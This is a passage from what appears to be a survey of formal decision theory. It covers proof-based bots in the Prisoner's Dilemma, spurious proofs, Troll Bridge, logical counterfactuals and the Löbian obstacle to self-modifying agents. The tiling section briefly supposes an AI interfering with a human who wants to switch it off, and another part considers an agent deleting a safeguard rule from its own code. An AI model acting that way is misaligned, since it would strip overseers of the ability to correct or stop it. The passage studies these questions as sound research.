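The names stand for "defect unless proof of cooperation" and "cooperate unless proof of defection". The limit on proof length can change the outcome even against simple opponents. With *k* = 10, CupodBot cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0, because ten characters are too few to prove that DefectBot defects. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

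Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what DupocBot does against itself. After a few minutes' discussion, about 95% expected the search to end without a proof and both programs to defect. A common reason was that a proof of cooperation would have to contain a proof that the other program finds a proof, and so on, and this endless series could never fit within *k* characters. Löb's argument avoids the series by using the sentence S instead.

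But the argument has to fit within the limit too. The *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* paper works out when it does. Let □ₙP mean that P has a proof of at most *n* characters, and let p(k) be a statement about a number *k*. Suppose the proof system proves, for every *k*,

□ₙ p(k) → p(k), where n = f(k)

If *f* grows fast enough, there is some threshold above which the system proves p(k) for every *k*.

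How fast *f* must grow depends on how many characters the nine lines of Löb's proof take. Writing down the number *k* takes about log *k* characters, so adapting a general proof to a particular *k* takes some multiple of log *k* characters. Line 4 then requires a proof that this proof exists. Let E(n) be the number of characters the system needs to verify that an *n*-character proof exists. The theorem requires f(k) to outgrow E(c log k) for every constant *c*. If E(n) is proportional to *n*, then *f* only has to grow faster than log *k*.

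For DupocBot, let p(k) be "DupocBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)". If p(k) has a proof of at most *k* characters, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, so the assumption holds with f(k) = k. This grows much faster than log *k*, so two DupocBots cooperate whenever *k* is large enough. The same argument, with cooperation and defection swapped, shows that two CupodBots defect. In both cases the programs perform the act that requires a proof. Two DupocBots therefore get 2 each and two CupodBots get 1 each, even though CupodBot seems kinder because it never defects against a cooperator.

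Nobody has calculated how large *k* must be, and Levine lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a specific proof system, E(n) is at most a polynomial of degree 16. That is sufficient, because the 16th power of log *k* eventually falls below *k*. But if the logarithm is to base 2, this happens only at about *k* = 2¹⁰⁸, a 33-digit number. The real threshold may be far lower, since the polynomial is only an upper limit on E(n).

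Searching for a proof takes much longer than reading one, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. Critch and colleagues point out that the order of the search doesn't affect the theorem. If both programs try the right proof first, they cooperate within a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary computer could run two DupocBots with a well-designed search.

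DupocBot can also cooperate with opponents other than a DupocBot with the same limit. Two different programs will cooperate if each does so when it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, provided that each allows longer proofs for opponents with longer code and both limits are high enough. However, DupocBot cooperates only with opponents whose cooperation it can verify. Critch and colleagues consider this requirement an advantage because it rewards programs that are easy to understand.

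A game against DupocBot also isn't entirely fair in the sense used for reflective consistency. DupocBot may cooperate with one program and defect against another that makes the same choices in every situation, because the second program's code is too tangled to analyse. An FDT agent with tangled code would therefore have a reason to rewrite itself, even if it didn't want to change any of its decisions. A game against FairBot is closer to fair, because FairBot treats two opponents alike whenever PA can prove that they always act alike.

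### Exchanging the two acts

Critch and colleagues conjectured, but could not prove, that DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates. The two programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they make opposite choices. But the symmetry may fail, because the letters C and D also occur in the proofs the programs search for, and an ordinary proof system need not treat the two letters alike.

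Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem by constructing a proof system that does. It consists of PA with two additional symbols, one for each act, and an axiom which states that one symbol denotes 0 and the other denotes 1, without specifying which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. The argument then has five steps:

1. Take any proof and exchange the two act symbols throughout. PA's axioms don't contain them and the new axiom treats them alike, so the result is still a valid proof of the same length. A sentence therefore has a proof within the limit exactly when the exchanged sentence has one.
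2. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot, including in the sentence it searches for, produces CupodBot. Doing the same to CupodBot produces DupocBot.
3. By step 1, a program's search succeeds exactly when the corresponding search by the exchanged program succeeds. So exchanging the acts in both players' programs reverses both players' choices.
4. If we do this to a game between DupocBot and CupodBot, we get the same game with the players in the other order. If both had cooperated, both would now have to defect, although the game is the same. They can't both have defected either, for the same reason. So one cooperates and the other defects.
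5. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

This holds for every *k*, however small. The code numbers by which proofs refer to programs don't change when the act symbols are exchanged, so Duclaux and colleagues instead refer to each program by an expression that contains the act symbols. Exchanging the symbols then produces the name of the mirror-image program. The result depends on this symmetrical system and does not settle what happens in every system that Critch and colleagues allowed.

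Duclaux and colleagues also wrote the whole theory in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It came to about 159,000 lines. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of them over about two months. About 96,000 lines establish the limit on the work needed to verify that a proof exists.

The same work exposed an error about a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues gave as an easy exercise the question of what it does against CooperateBot, and answered that it cooperates. In fact, when *k* is large, DIMCID defects against every program. In logic, "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is true whenever DIMCID doesn't cooperate, whatever the opponent does. A proof that DIMCID defects is therefore easily extended into a proof of the conditional, which makes DIMCID defect. By the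 bounded version of Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. (Spurious proofs cause similar trouble for agents that reason about their own choices.)

A related program, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". It avoids this trap because a proof that CIMCIC defects would also prove the conditional, which would make CIMCIC cooperate. A system that proves only truths therefore cannot prove that CIMCIC defects. Critch and colleagues showed that CIMCIC cooperates with itself and with DupocBot when *k* is large, and that no opponent can exploit it.

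### Proving that a search has failed

CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects against it and doesn't find one, even though DupocBot does defect. DupocBot defects only because its own proof search fails. Proving that it defects therefore requires proving that no proof of at most *k* symbols exists, which can take more than *k* symbols.

Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program called AntiBot, which searches all proofs of up to *k* symbols for a proof of "AntiBot defects against AntiBot". If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise, it defects. If such a proof existed, AntiBot would cooperate and the proof system would have proved a falsehood. So there isn't one, and AntiBot defects. Suppose that whenever a search of *k* symbols fails, a proof of at most *k* symbols shows what the program does as a result. Then "AntiBot defects against AntiBot" would have a proof of at most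 *k* symbols, which is a contradiction.

This leaves some games unresolved. CupodTrollBot, for example, defects if it can prove that its opponent's text is exactly CupodBot's, and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot its search fails, so it cooperates. But DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove, within *k* symbols, that CupodTrollBot's search of up to *k* symbols fails. Both programs cooperate if a proof that short exists; otherwise DupocBot defects while CupodTrollBot cooperates.

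Whether DupocBot can find the proof it needs depends on an unsolved problem in logic. For any particular *n*, the proof system can prove that none of its proofs of up to *n* symbols leads to a contradiction, since there are only finitely many to check. Nobody knows whether it can do this in about *n* symbols. Showing that DupocBot finds its proof would also show that the system can. Duclaux and colleagues compared twelve programs, and nine of the 78 pairings, which include each program's game against itself, remain open for this reason. In their main results they assume that the required proofs are too long, and they repeat the calculations on the opposite assumption.

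PrudentBot faces the same obstacle when the length of its proofs is limited. The original PrudentBot uses PA+1 to prove that FairBot's search against DefectBot fails. Both searches in Duclaux and colleagues' version use the same system and the same *k*, so this PrudentBot has to prove that a search as long as its own fails. If proofs of failure are too long, it defects against DupocBot and its own copies, and gets no more than DefectBot would. If they are short enough, it cooperates with both.

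### Eight programs in competition

Duclaux and colleagues also asked which programs players would choose from a fixed list of eight. In this part of the paper, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. All the programs that search for proofs have the same large *k*. Starred entries assume that the necessary proofs of failure are too long.

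| Program | Cooperates if | Gets against DupocBot |
|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | always | 2 |
| **DefectBot** | never | 0 |
| **TitForTatBot** | the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot | 2 |
| **DBot** | the opponent defects against DefectBot | −1* |
| **OBot** | the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | 0 |
| **EBot** | the opponent defects against DefectBot, and cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors it | −1* |
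| **DupocBot** | it proves that the opponent cooperates with it | 2 |
| **CupodBot** | it finds no proof that the opponent defects against it | −1 |

Players may choose a program at random with fixed probabilities. The equilibria fall into three groups:

- **Full cooperation.** Both players always cooperate and get 2 each. They choose DupocBot, alone or mixed with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both.
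- **Partial cooperation.** Each player chooses CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. Both cooperate with probability 11/18, and each gets 1.5 on average.
- **Full defection.** Both players always defect and get 0. They choose DefectBot, or mix it with OBot up to a third of the time.

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DupocBot with a probability of at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of these equilibria. DupocBot is needed to make defection unprofitable. Suppose a player chooses CooperateBot with probability *c* and DupocBot otherwise. DefectBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and 0 from DupocBot, or 3*c* on average. This exceeds the mutual cooperation payoff of 2 if *c* is above 2/3, so the player must choose DupocBot at least a third of the time. TitForTatBot also defects against DefectBot, so adding it lowers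 the required share of DupocBot, but not to zero, because OBot exploits TitForTatBot. These shares depend on the payoffs. If mutual defection gave 1 and being exploited gave 0, DefectBot would get 1 + 2*c* against the mixture of CooperateBot and DupocBot, and the player would have to choose DupocBot at least half the time.

To see which equilibria a population might reach, Duclaux and colleagues simulated 1,000 populations with randomly chosen starting shares of the eight programs. Programs met at random, and those with above-average payoffs became more common. All 1,000 ended in full cooperation, and DupocBot made up at least 15% of the final population in each. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived alongside it in 955 of them.

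When the researchers instead assumed that proofs of failure are short enough, 959 populations reached full cooperation and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended. Under the original assumption, adding CupodTrollBot and a counterpart aimed at DupocBot, each designed to defect against a single target, reduced the share that reached full cooperation to 97.5%. The counterpart cooperates with DefectBot and defects against DupocBot, so it helps defectors survive.

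These results apply only to the programs on the list, which doesn't include PrudentBot. Critch and colleagues suggest that PrudentBots might drive CooperateBots out of a population, which would make it harder for DefectBots to survive. Whether a PrudentBot could invade a cooperative population depends partly on the unsolved problem about proof length. PrudentBot would get 3 from each CooperateBot but 0 from each TitForTatBot, which defects against programs that exploit CooperateBot. If proofs of failure are too long, PrudentBot would also get 0 from each DupocBot, so it would do better than the existing programs only if CooperateBots made up more than two-thirds of the population. No fully cooperative equilibrium has such a high proportion. If proofs of failure are short enough, PrudentBot would get 2 from each DupocBot and could invade whenever CooperateBots were more than twice as common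 as TitForTatBots.

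## Reasoning about one's own output

FairBot and DupocBot choose by proving things about their opponents. An agent that follows UDT also has to work out what would happen if its own program gave each of its possible outputs. Dai left this to an unspecified "mathematical intuition". Vladimir Slepnev replaced it with a proof search, which makes the theory precise but can lead an agent to take $5 when it could have had $10.

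### Searching for the best provable outcome

Soares and Fallenstein set out a version of this idea called proof-based UDT. The agent has its own source code, a program that describes its environment, a list of policies and a list of outcomes.

```
for each outcome o, from best to worst:
    for each policy π:
        if PA proves "if my output is π, the outcome is o": output π
output the first policy on the list
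```

The environment may contain the agent's code in several places, for example in a copy of the agent or in an opponent's prediction of it. The designer doesn't have to mark these places, because any proof that derives the outcome from the agent's output must account for all of them.

In Retro Blackmail, a researcher uses the agent's old code to predict whether it will pay. Soares and Fallenstein leave out the patch and ask only whether the agent pays. The possible outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150, and the agent first looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to 0. If its output is "pay", the researcher predicts this and releases the virus, so the agent finds no proof that paying leads to 0. If its output is "refuse", the researcher predicts this from the same code and doesn't release the virus. PA can prove that refusing leads to 0, so the agent refuses.

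No computer can run this algorithm as it stands, because it assumes an oracle that can always determine whether PA has a proof of a given statement. The algorithm also needs the outcomes to be provable. If they depend on chance, or on another agent that is itself searching for proofs about this one, PA may prove nothing useful, and the agent then outputs the first policy on its list, even if that policy is bad.

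### The 5-and-10 problem

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that cares only about money and has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. In PA, a conditional with a false "if" part is true, so "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true whenever the agent doesn't take the $10. The paper shows how this can affect the agent. The same feature of logic made DIMCID defect against everyone.

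Their agent looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Each bill is worth its face value, so one would expect the search to fail. But let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".

1. Suppose PA proves P. An agent that searches for long enough finds the proof and takes the $5, because 5 is more than 0.
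2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. PA can prove this from the code of the agent and its environment.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The proof is valid, but its conclusion about the $10 is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. More thinking won't help the agent, since everything it has proved is true. This is a problem for any test of reflective consistency, since an agent may approve of its own procedure only because it misjudges what it would get by acting differently.

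The example is slightly rigged, as Demski and Garrabrant admit, because the agent takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 when it doesn't. In a fairer design, the agent would look for any proofs about what each bill yields and take the bill with the higher proven value. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the $10, because it is very easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value.

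Slepnev shows in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* that this safeguard is fragile. His agent receives proofs from a separate program and acts on a proof only after checking that it is valid. Suppose that program is malicious and looks only for a proof of "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and otherwise it gets at most $5". By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, so the agent receives it, finds no mistake and takes the $5.

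The same thing can happen without malice. Suppose the environment does a long calculation before it pays out the $10. A genuine proof that the $10 is worth more has to follow that calculation, but a spurious proof can ignore it because the agent never takes the $10. A program that searches proofs from shortest to longest may then find the spurious one first.

### Playing chicken

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) describes a repair that Nesov proposed, which researchers call playing chicken with the universe. Before the agent looks for proofs about payoffs, it checks whether PA proves, of any act, that the agent won't take it. If it finds such a proof, it takes that act at once. PA would then have proved something false, so if PA proves only truths, the agent never finds such a proof. With this rule in place, PA cannot rule out any act, so it cannot prove things about an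 act merely because the agent won't take it.

The drawback of this rule is that the agent can never prove what it will do, even when it chooses between $5 and $10. A proof that it will take the $10 would also prove that it won't take the $5, and the rule would then make it take the $5. Benson-Tilsen finds it unsatisfactory that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. He also says it is unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its code. The rule is never triggered, so the agent might think that deleting it would do no harm, though this would let spurious proofs back in.

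A designer can get the same protection by choosing the order in which the agent searches. Benson-Tilsen studies an agent that goes through a list of possible payoffs for each act in a fixed order, stores the first one that PA proves, and then takes the act with the highest stored payoff. For each act, it stores either the true payoff or the first one on the list. If PA proves a false payoff for an act, it also proves the true one. Both can hold only if the agent doesn't take the act, so PA proves that it doesn't. PA then proves every payoff for that act, so the agent stores the first one on the list.

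With the two bills, and ties going to the $10, his theorem implies that the agent takes the $5 exactly when the first payoff it checks for the $10 is below $5 and also below the first payoff it checks for the $5. For example, it might first check $0 for the $10 and $5 for the $5. If PA proved that the agent won't take the $10, the agent would store those two payoffs and so wouldn't take the $10. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent won't take the $10.

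The agent avoids this if, for every act, it tries to prove the best possible payoff before any lower one. If it proved that it won't take the $10, it would then record the best payoff for the $10 and take the $10, just as an agent playing chicken would. Benson-Tilsen proves that no other search order guarantees the best choice whatever the true payoffs are. Proof-based UDT already searches in this order. The guarantee assumes that payoffs depend only on which act the agent takes, and that PA can prove what the chosen act yields.

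Neither repair helps an agent to judge other programs. Soares and Fallenstein apply proof-based UDT to a program that always outputs "Low". Outputting "High" would yield 3, "Med" 2 and "Low" 1. PA proves that the program never outputs "Med", so it also proves that if the program outputs "Med", the outcome is 3. If the algorithm considers "Med" before "High", it therefore picks "Med" as the best policy. If UDT found such a proof about itself, it would act on the proof and thereby refute it, but the constant program outputs "Low" whatever anyone proves about it. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether a program this simple is any more an agent than a rock with "Low" written on it.

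### Acts the agent is sure it won't take

Most agents will have to use probabilities instead of proofs. But an agent that uses conditional probabilities, as EDT does, still can't evaluate taking the $10 if it is certain that it won't, because the probabilities conditional on taking the $10 are then undefined.

If an agent is slightly uncertain about what it will do, the probabilities conditional on each action are defined but not necessarily sensible. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose the left path is worth 5 and the right path 10, but a damaged agent goes on to make mistakes that reduce its payoff by 100. Conditional on going right, the agent expects 10 − 100 = −90, so it goes left. Its probabilities are accurate, but only because it goes left whenever it is undamaged.

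One remedy is to make the agent sometimes act at random, so that it learns from experience what each act yields. An agent that repeatedly chooses between the two bills would eventually take the $10 by chance and find that it is worth $10. This works only if the agent can't predict when it will act at random, because otherwise it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices.

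Even then, the agent learns what happens when it acts unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes the same action as a rule. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants to hire someone who wouldn't steal. An occasional random theft might go well for the agent, because the interviewer can't foresee it or doesn't think one anomaly is worth punishing. The agent could conclude that stealing is worthwhile, even though it wouldn't get the job if it had a policy of stealing.

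### Troll Bridge

Playing chicken also creates a new problem, which Abram Demski describes in *Troll Bridge* and credits mainly to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a river by a bridge, which is worth 10 if all goes well, or wade through the stream, which is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses it for a bad reason, and the agent then gets −10. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent takes the act with the highest payoff that PA can prove, and wades if there is a tie or no proof. PA can reason as follows:

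1. Suppose PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves a higher payoff for crossing. So PA proves two different payoffs for crossing, and therefore proves that the agent doesn't cross.
3. Since PA has ruled out crossing, it proves that crossing yields 10, as it proves anything else about crossing. It can check that this proof exists and that the agent crosses when there is such a proof, so it proves that the agent does cross. PA is therefore inconsistent.
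4. The troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
5. So if "if the agent crosses, it gets −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is provable.

The agent therefore wades. Wading is understandable for an agent that relies on proofs, because the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and PA can't prove its own consistency. But the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode seems wrong, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

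Even an agent that uses probabilities can fail to take a calculated risk. Suppose it crosses at once if it assigns crossing a probability of 0, wades at once if it assigns wading a probability of 0, and otherwise takes the act with the higher expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule. Now suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, but crosses anyway. Expected utility would have favored wading, so the agent must have crossed because of the first rule, and the bridge explodes. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, so it wades.

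The agent wades however small the loss from an explosion, because it considers the explosion certain. If the loss were only 0.000001, even an agent that thought an explosion 99.9999% likely would do better to cross, since it would expect to gain 0.000001 × 10 − 0.999999 × 0.000001, or about 0.000009.

Experience doesn't fix this either. Demski considers an agent that learns from repeated crossings and gradually improves its probabilities for mathematical statements. The troll also punishes it for crossing at random. The agent may cross safely for a long time, getting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops crossing. An agent that learns only from rewards and never reasons about proofs will keep crossing if it starts out confident enough that crossing is a good idea.

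Demski compares Troll Bridge to the smoking lesion. An EDT agent won't smoke if smoking is evidence of a lesion, and the agent in Troll Bridge won't cross because crossing would be evidence that its logic is broken. Demski has defended EDT against other examples of this kind, but says those defences fail here.

### Is it a mistake not to cross?

A reader of Demski's post thinks the agent that relies on proofs is perfectly sane. If it crossed, it must have proved that crossing was safe, and therefore that its own logic was consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge would blow up.

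Demski replies with an example from chess. A player sees that moving her queen into danger will force checkmate in four moves. But she reasons that only bad players put their queens in danger, so if she made the move, she would be a bad player and would bungle the checkmate. She therefore rejects a good move. Demski thinks one should work out a move's consequences before deciding whether making it would be foolish.

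The reader points out that a player whose skill varies from day to day might be right to avoid moves that are dangerous on a bad day. Demski agrees, but he objects to a player calling a move foolish only because she would play badly after making it. He concedes that the agent that relies on proofs may have a separate reason not to cross, because it never takes risks and can't prove that the bridge is safe. The agent that uses probabilities doesn't have that reason, and Demski considers its reasoning "completely wrong".

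Another reader distinguishes the agent from an observer. Someone who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, because this agent crosses only if something has gone wrong with its logic. But when the agent is deciding, it should consider only what its crossing would cause. This diagnosis seems right, but it leaves open how to separate the effects of a program's output from everything else the output implies. And an agent that ignored all non-causal implications of its choice would defect against its twin, as a CDT agent does.

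A defender of the agent could also say that its proof is correct. If PA is consistent, the agent doesn't cross, so "if it crosses, the bridge explodes" is true. The dispute is about whether a conditional that is true in this way is a good reason not to cross, and the 5-and-10 problem suggests it isn't.

### Supposing that a program does something else

These agents lack a satisfactory logical counterfactual, a way to suppose that a fixed program outputs something other than what it does. A designer can sometimes do without one by replacing the agent with a different program and working out what would follow. Benson-Tilsen notes that an agent could evaluate policies this way too, and would then value both bills correctly. But if an agent playing against its twin imagines replacing only itself, the twin stays the same, and defecting looks better by 1.

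Soares and Fallenstein also consider a diagram with a node for the agent's algorithm, as in FDT. Suppose an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The diagram should show the opponent's act as depending on the agent's algorithm and on a separate source of chance. The expected payoff is then 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 for defecting. Here the connection between the agent's algorithm and the opponent's act is part of the problem description. It is much less clear what to draw when an opponent relies on a rough model of the agent and never refers to its code.

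Scott Garrabrant conjectured, roughly, that if PA has a short proof that an act leads to one result, and only much longer proofs that it leads to another, then the act would really lead to the first result. Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent with two acts. Act 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and act 2 yields 5. The agent takes act 1 only if it finds a proof, within some length limit, that act 1 yields 10.

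There is a short proof that act 1 pays 0, much like the proof in Troll Bridge. No proof within the limit shows that act 1 pays 10, because the agent would find such a proof and take act 1, and then PA could quickly prove a contradiction. So by Garrabrant's conjecture, the agent would get 0 from act 1, although PA is presumably consistent and we would expect the agent to get 10. Eisenstat attributes this to backward reasoning in the short proof, from the act to the successful search that must have caused it. Pearl's *do* operator rules out such reasoning about physical causes, but Eisenstat says nobody has a good equivalent for logic.

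It might also be possible to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) constructs logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the trouble Löb's theorem causes. But the agents in these examples search for ordinary proofs in PA, where the theorem still holds.

Demski suggests that an agent should learn its counterfactual expectations from experience instead of deducing them. The expectations have to be accurate whenever the agent takes the act, but they needn't agree with what it can prove about acts it doesn't take. An agent that has safely crossed many similar bridges could keep expecting 10 from crossing, even if it could prove that crossing implies −10. A reader worries that an agent willing to ignore a valid proof here might ignore good evidence elsewhere. Demski answers that such a proof isn't really evidence about what crossing would lead to, and that an agent which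 crosses would never find it. On this account, the agent must still have tried the act, or something similar, in a way that resembles doing it as a policy.

The researcher Jessica Taylor has proposed letting the agent's policy determine its source code. Suppose the agent's code makes it go left, and it wonders what would happen if it went right. It supposes that its programmers wrote different code, rather than that the same code gives a different output, which is impossible. A proof that its actual code outputs "left" then implies nothing about what would follow from going right, so the agent doesn't need to play chicken.

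The difficulty is that a world with different code may differ in other ways too. Suppose an agent has gone left many times and got $10 each time, while going right is worth $5. To consider going right, it must imagine a version of itself that goes right despite this experience. If programmers write such code mainly in worlds where going right pays $100, the agent would have a reason to go right, even though it would earn $5 less by doing so in its own world. Taylor replies that it is even stranger to suppose that a program designed to choose the best option chooses a worse one. Even if that is true, the proposal still needs a rule for which worlds to imagine. Taylor doesn't consider the proposal a finished theory, and some versions of it might still fail on Troll Bridge.

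### Learning which promises to believe

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid defining what an agent would have received from options it did not choose. They begin with a choice between two options. Option A pays ½. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A on this problem, and 0 if it chooses B. Suppose the agent always makes the best choice and has perfect knowledge of logic, so it knows everything that follows from its own code. If it is going to choose A, it knows that B pays 1, so it chooses B. If it is going to choose B, it knows that B pays 0, so it chooses A. Both cases are contradictory, so no such agent exists.

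Their theory is about agents that face a long series of decisions and have limited time to calculate. Each time, the agent makes a choice and estimates the reward it will get, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

- Its estimates are not, on average, higher than its actual rewards in the long run.
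- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose the agent repeatedly faces options A and B, and one hypothesis always recommends A and promises a reward of ½. This promise always holds, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely many times and must eventually estimate its own reward to be at least ½. By the first condition, it must then get at least ½ on average. B always gives 0, so the agent has to choose A nearly all the time. Another hypothesis may recommend B and promise 1, but it falls short by 1 whenever the agent tests it. The agent can test it rarely enough that the tests don't lower its average reward.

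The same argument resolves a repeated 5-and-10 problem. Let the $5 bill be worth 0.5 and the $10 bill be worth 1. A hypothesis that recommends the $10 bill and promises a reward of 1 is always accurate, so the agent must learn to take the $10 nearly every time. It can't keep believing that the $10 is worth nothing, even if it has a valid proof that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing.

The theory also covers mathematical questions that are too hard for the agent. Suppose the agent can either take a fixed sum or make a bet that pays 1 if a remote binary digit of π is 1. If it can't predict such digits better than chance, it learns to bet when the sum is below ½ and to take the sum when it is above ½. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that agents with limited computing power can meet both conditions.

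These results hold only in the limit, so an agent may take the $5 many times before it learns not to. The agent also learns to choose whatever yields the most in the present decision, regardless of how this affects later ones. The theory does not cover an agent that faces a problem only once, as in Nesov's counterfactual mugging.

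## Trusting one's own future decisions

An agent deciding whether to keep its code has to judge choices it hasn't made yet and usually can't predict. A chess program can't list the moves it will play in next week's games, and if it could, it wouldn't need to think again when it played them. An agent that builds a cleverer successor can't predict its successor's choices either. In a 2013 paper on self-modifying AI, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff therefore required that an agent be able to approve a later agent without knowing exactly what it will do. They called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The agent has to base its approval on something more general, such as the rule by which the later agent chooses.

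Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other. The two may be the same agent at different times. A property tiles if the agent's earlier stages would not prefer to modify its later stages in a way that removes the property. The same definition covers a human deciding whether to leave an AI alone, and an AI that could interfere with a human who wants to switch it off.

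### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied an agent that performs an act only if it has proved the act safe, meaning the act either achieves the agent's goal or changes nothing. It uses a proof system T at least as strong as PA. Suppose the agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T.

1. The agent can read the successor's code, so it can prove that the successor performs an act *b* only if T proves "*b* is safe".
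2. Before it builds the successor, the agent must prove that every act the successor performs will be safe.
3. To get from step 1 to step 2, T must prove "if T proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe" for every *b* that the successor might perform.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for acts that it proves safe anyway.

The agent would therefore have to prove each of the successor's possible acts safe in advance, which the Vingean principle was meant to avoid. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, also affects an agent that doesn't modify its own code, because it will later act on proofs it hasn't yet seen.

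The agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system. PA can't prove that everything it proves is true, but logicians can add axioms to PA to get a theory that proves this about PA, then repeat the step to get higher levels. An agent that starts 100 levels above PA can build a successor at level 99, which can build one at level 98. After 100 generations, the latest agent reasons in PA itself and can't approve any successor that also reasons in PA. Starting at an infinite level doesn't help, because any descending series of levels ends after finitely many steps.

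Each successor can also prove less than its parent. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new heads after each cut. The player always wins eventually, whatever order they cut in. PA can prove this for hydras of any particular height but not for all heights at once. A theory that trusts PA can prove it for all heights at once.

### Attempted repairs

If the agent's rule is relaxed so that an act is acceptable when it is safe or when T proves that it is acceptable, then "if T proves that *b* is acceptable, *b* is acceptable" is true by definition. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that every act is acceptable, however harmful.

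Yudkowsky and Herreshoff tried an infinite series of theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each of which trusts the next. In the simplest version, T₀ can show that any of its own proofs becomes a proof in T₁ when every index is raised by 1. Since T₀ trusts T₁, it therefore trusts itself, which makes it inconsistent. To prevent this, they let Tₙ trust Tₙ₊₁ only if *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard theory of sets. T₀ can prove this condition for any particular *n* but not for all *n*, so it can no longer show that all its proofs become proofs in T₁.

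This makes the theories consistent, and each agent can approve a successor that uses the next theory in the series. But T₀ can prove that T₀ would be inconsistent if the condition held for every *n*. It therefore proves that some *n* encodes a contradiction in ZF. An agent that relied on T₀ would be certain that ZF is inconsistent, which mathematicians have no reason to believe.

The other repair adds a symbol κ to T, standing for an unspecified whole number. If κ is above zero, the agent may take any statement the new theory proves, replace κ with κ − 1 in it, and treat the result as true. When a successor proves an act safe for κ steps, its parent can conclude that the act is safe for κ − 1 steps. Parent and successor use the same theory, and we can see from outside that κ could be as large as we like. The agent, however, gets a guarantee for an unknown number of steps, and it isn't clear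 what it would mean for an agent to believe such a theory.

Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) supplements provability with assertibility, which allows a system to affirm its own soundness in a limited sense. This isn't enough for self-modification, because a machine that modifies itself has to vouch in advance for every judgement its successor might make. Weaver therefore lets the successor think but not act. In practice, this could mean allowing a machine to rewrite only certain parts of its code.

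The blog post *Working through a small tiling result* suggests that the agent should prove that a proof of safety will exist later, instead of proving safety directly. The agent already knows from step 1 that its successor will have such a proof, and an outsider who trusts T can infer that the successor's acts will be safe. The post describes the method as probably brittle. In its simplest form, it fails if the successor also follows this relaxed rule. The agent then knows only that T will prove that T proves the act safe, and unless it trusts T, it can't conclude that T will prove the act safe.

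The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* points out that most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use logics of knowledge or belief that become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about themselves. One of these logics includes the rule that an agent never believes a contradiction, and the argument for Löb's theorem shows that a logic with this rule proves a contradiction.

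### Expected values instead of proofs

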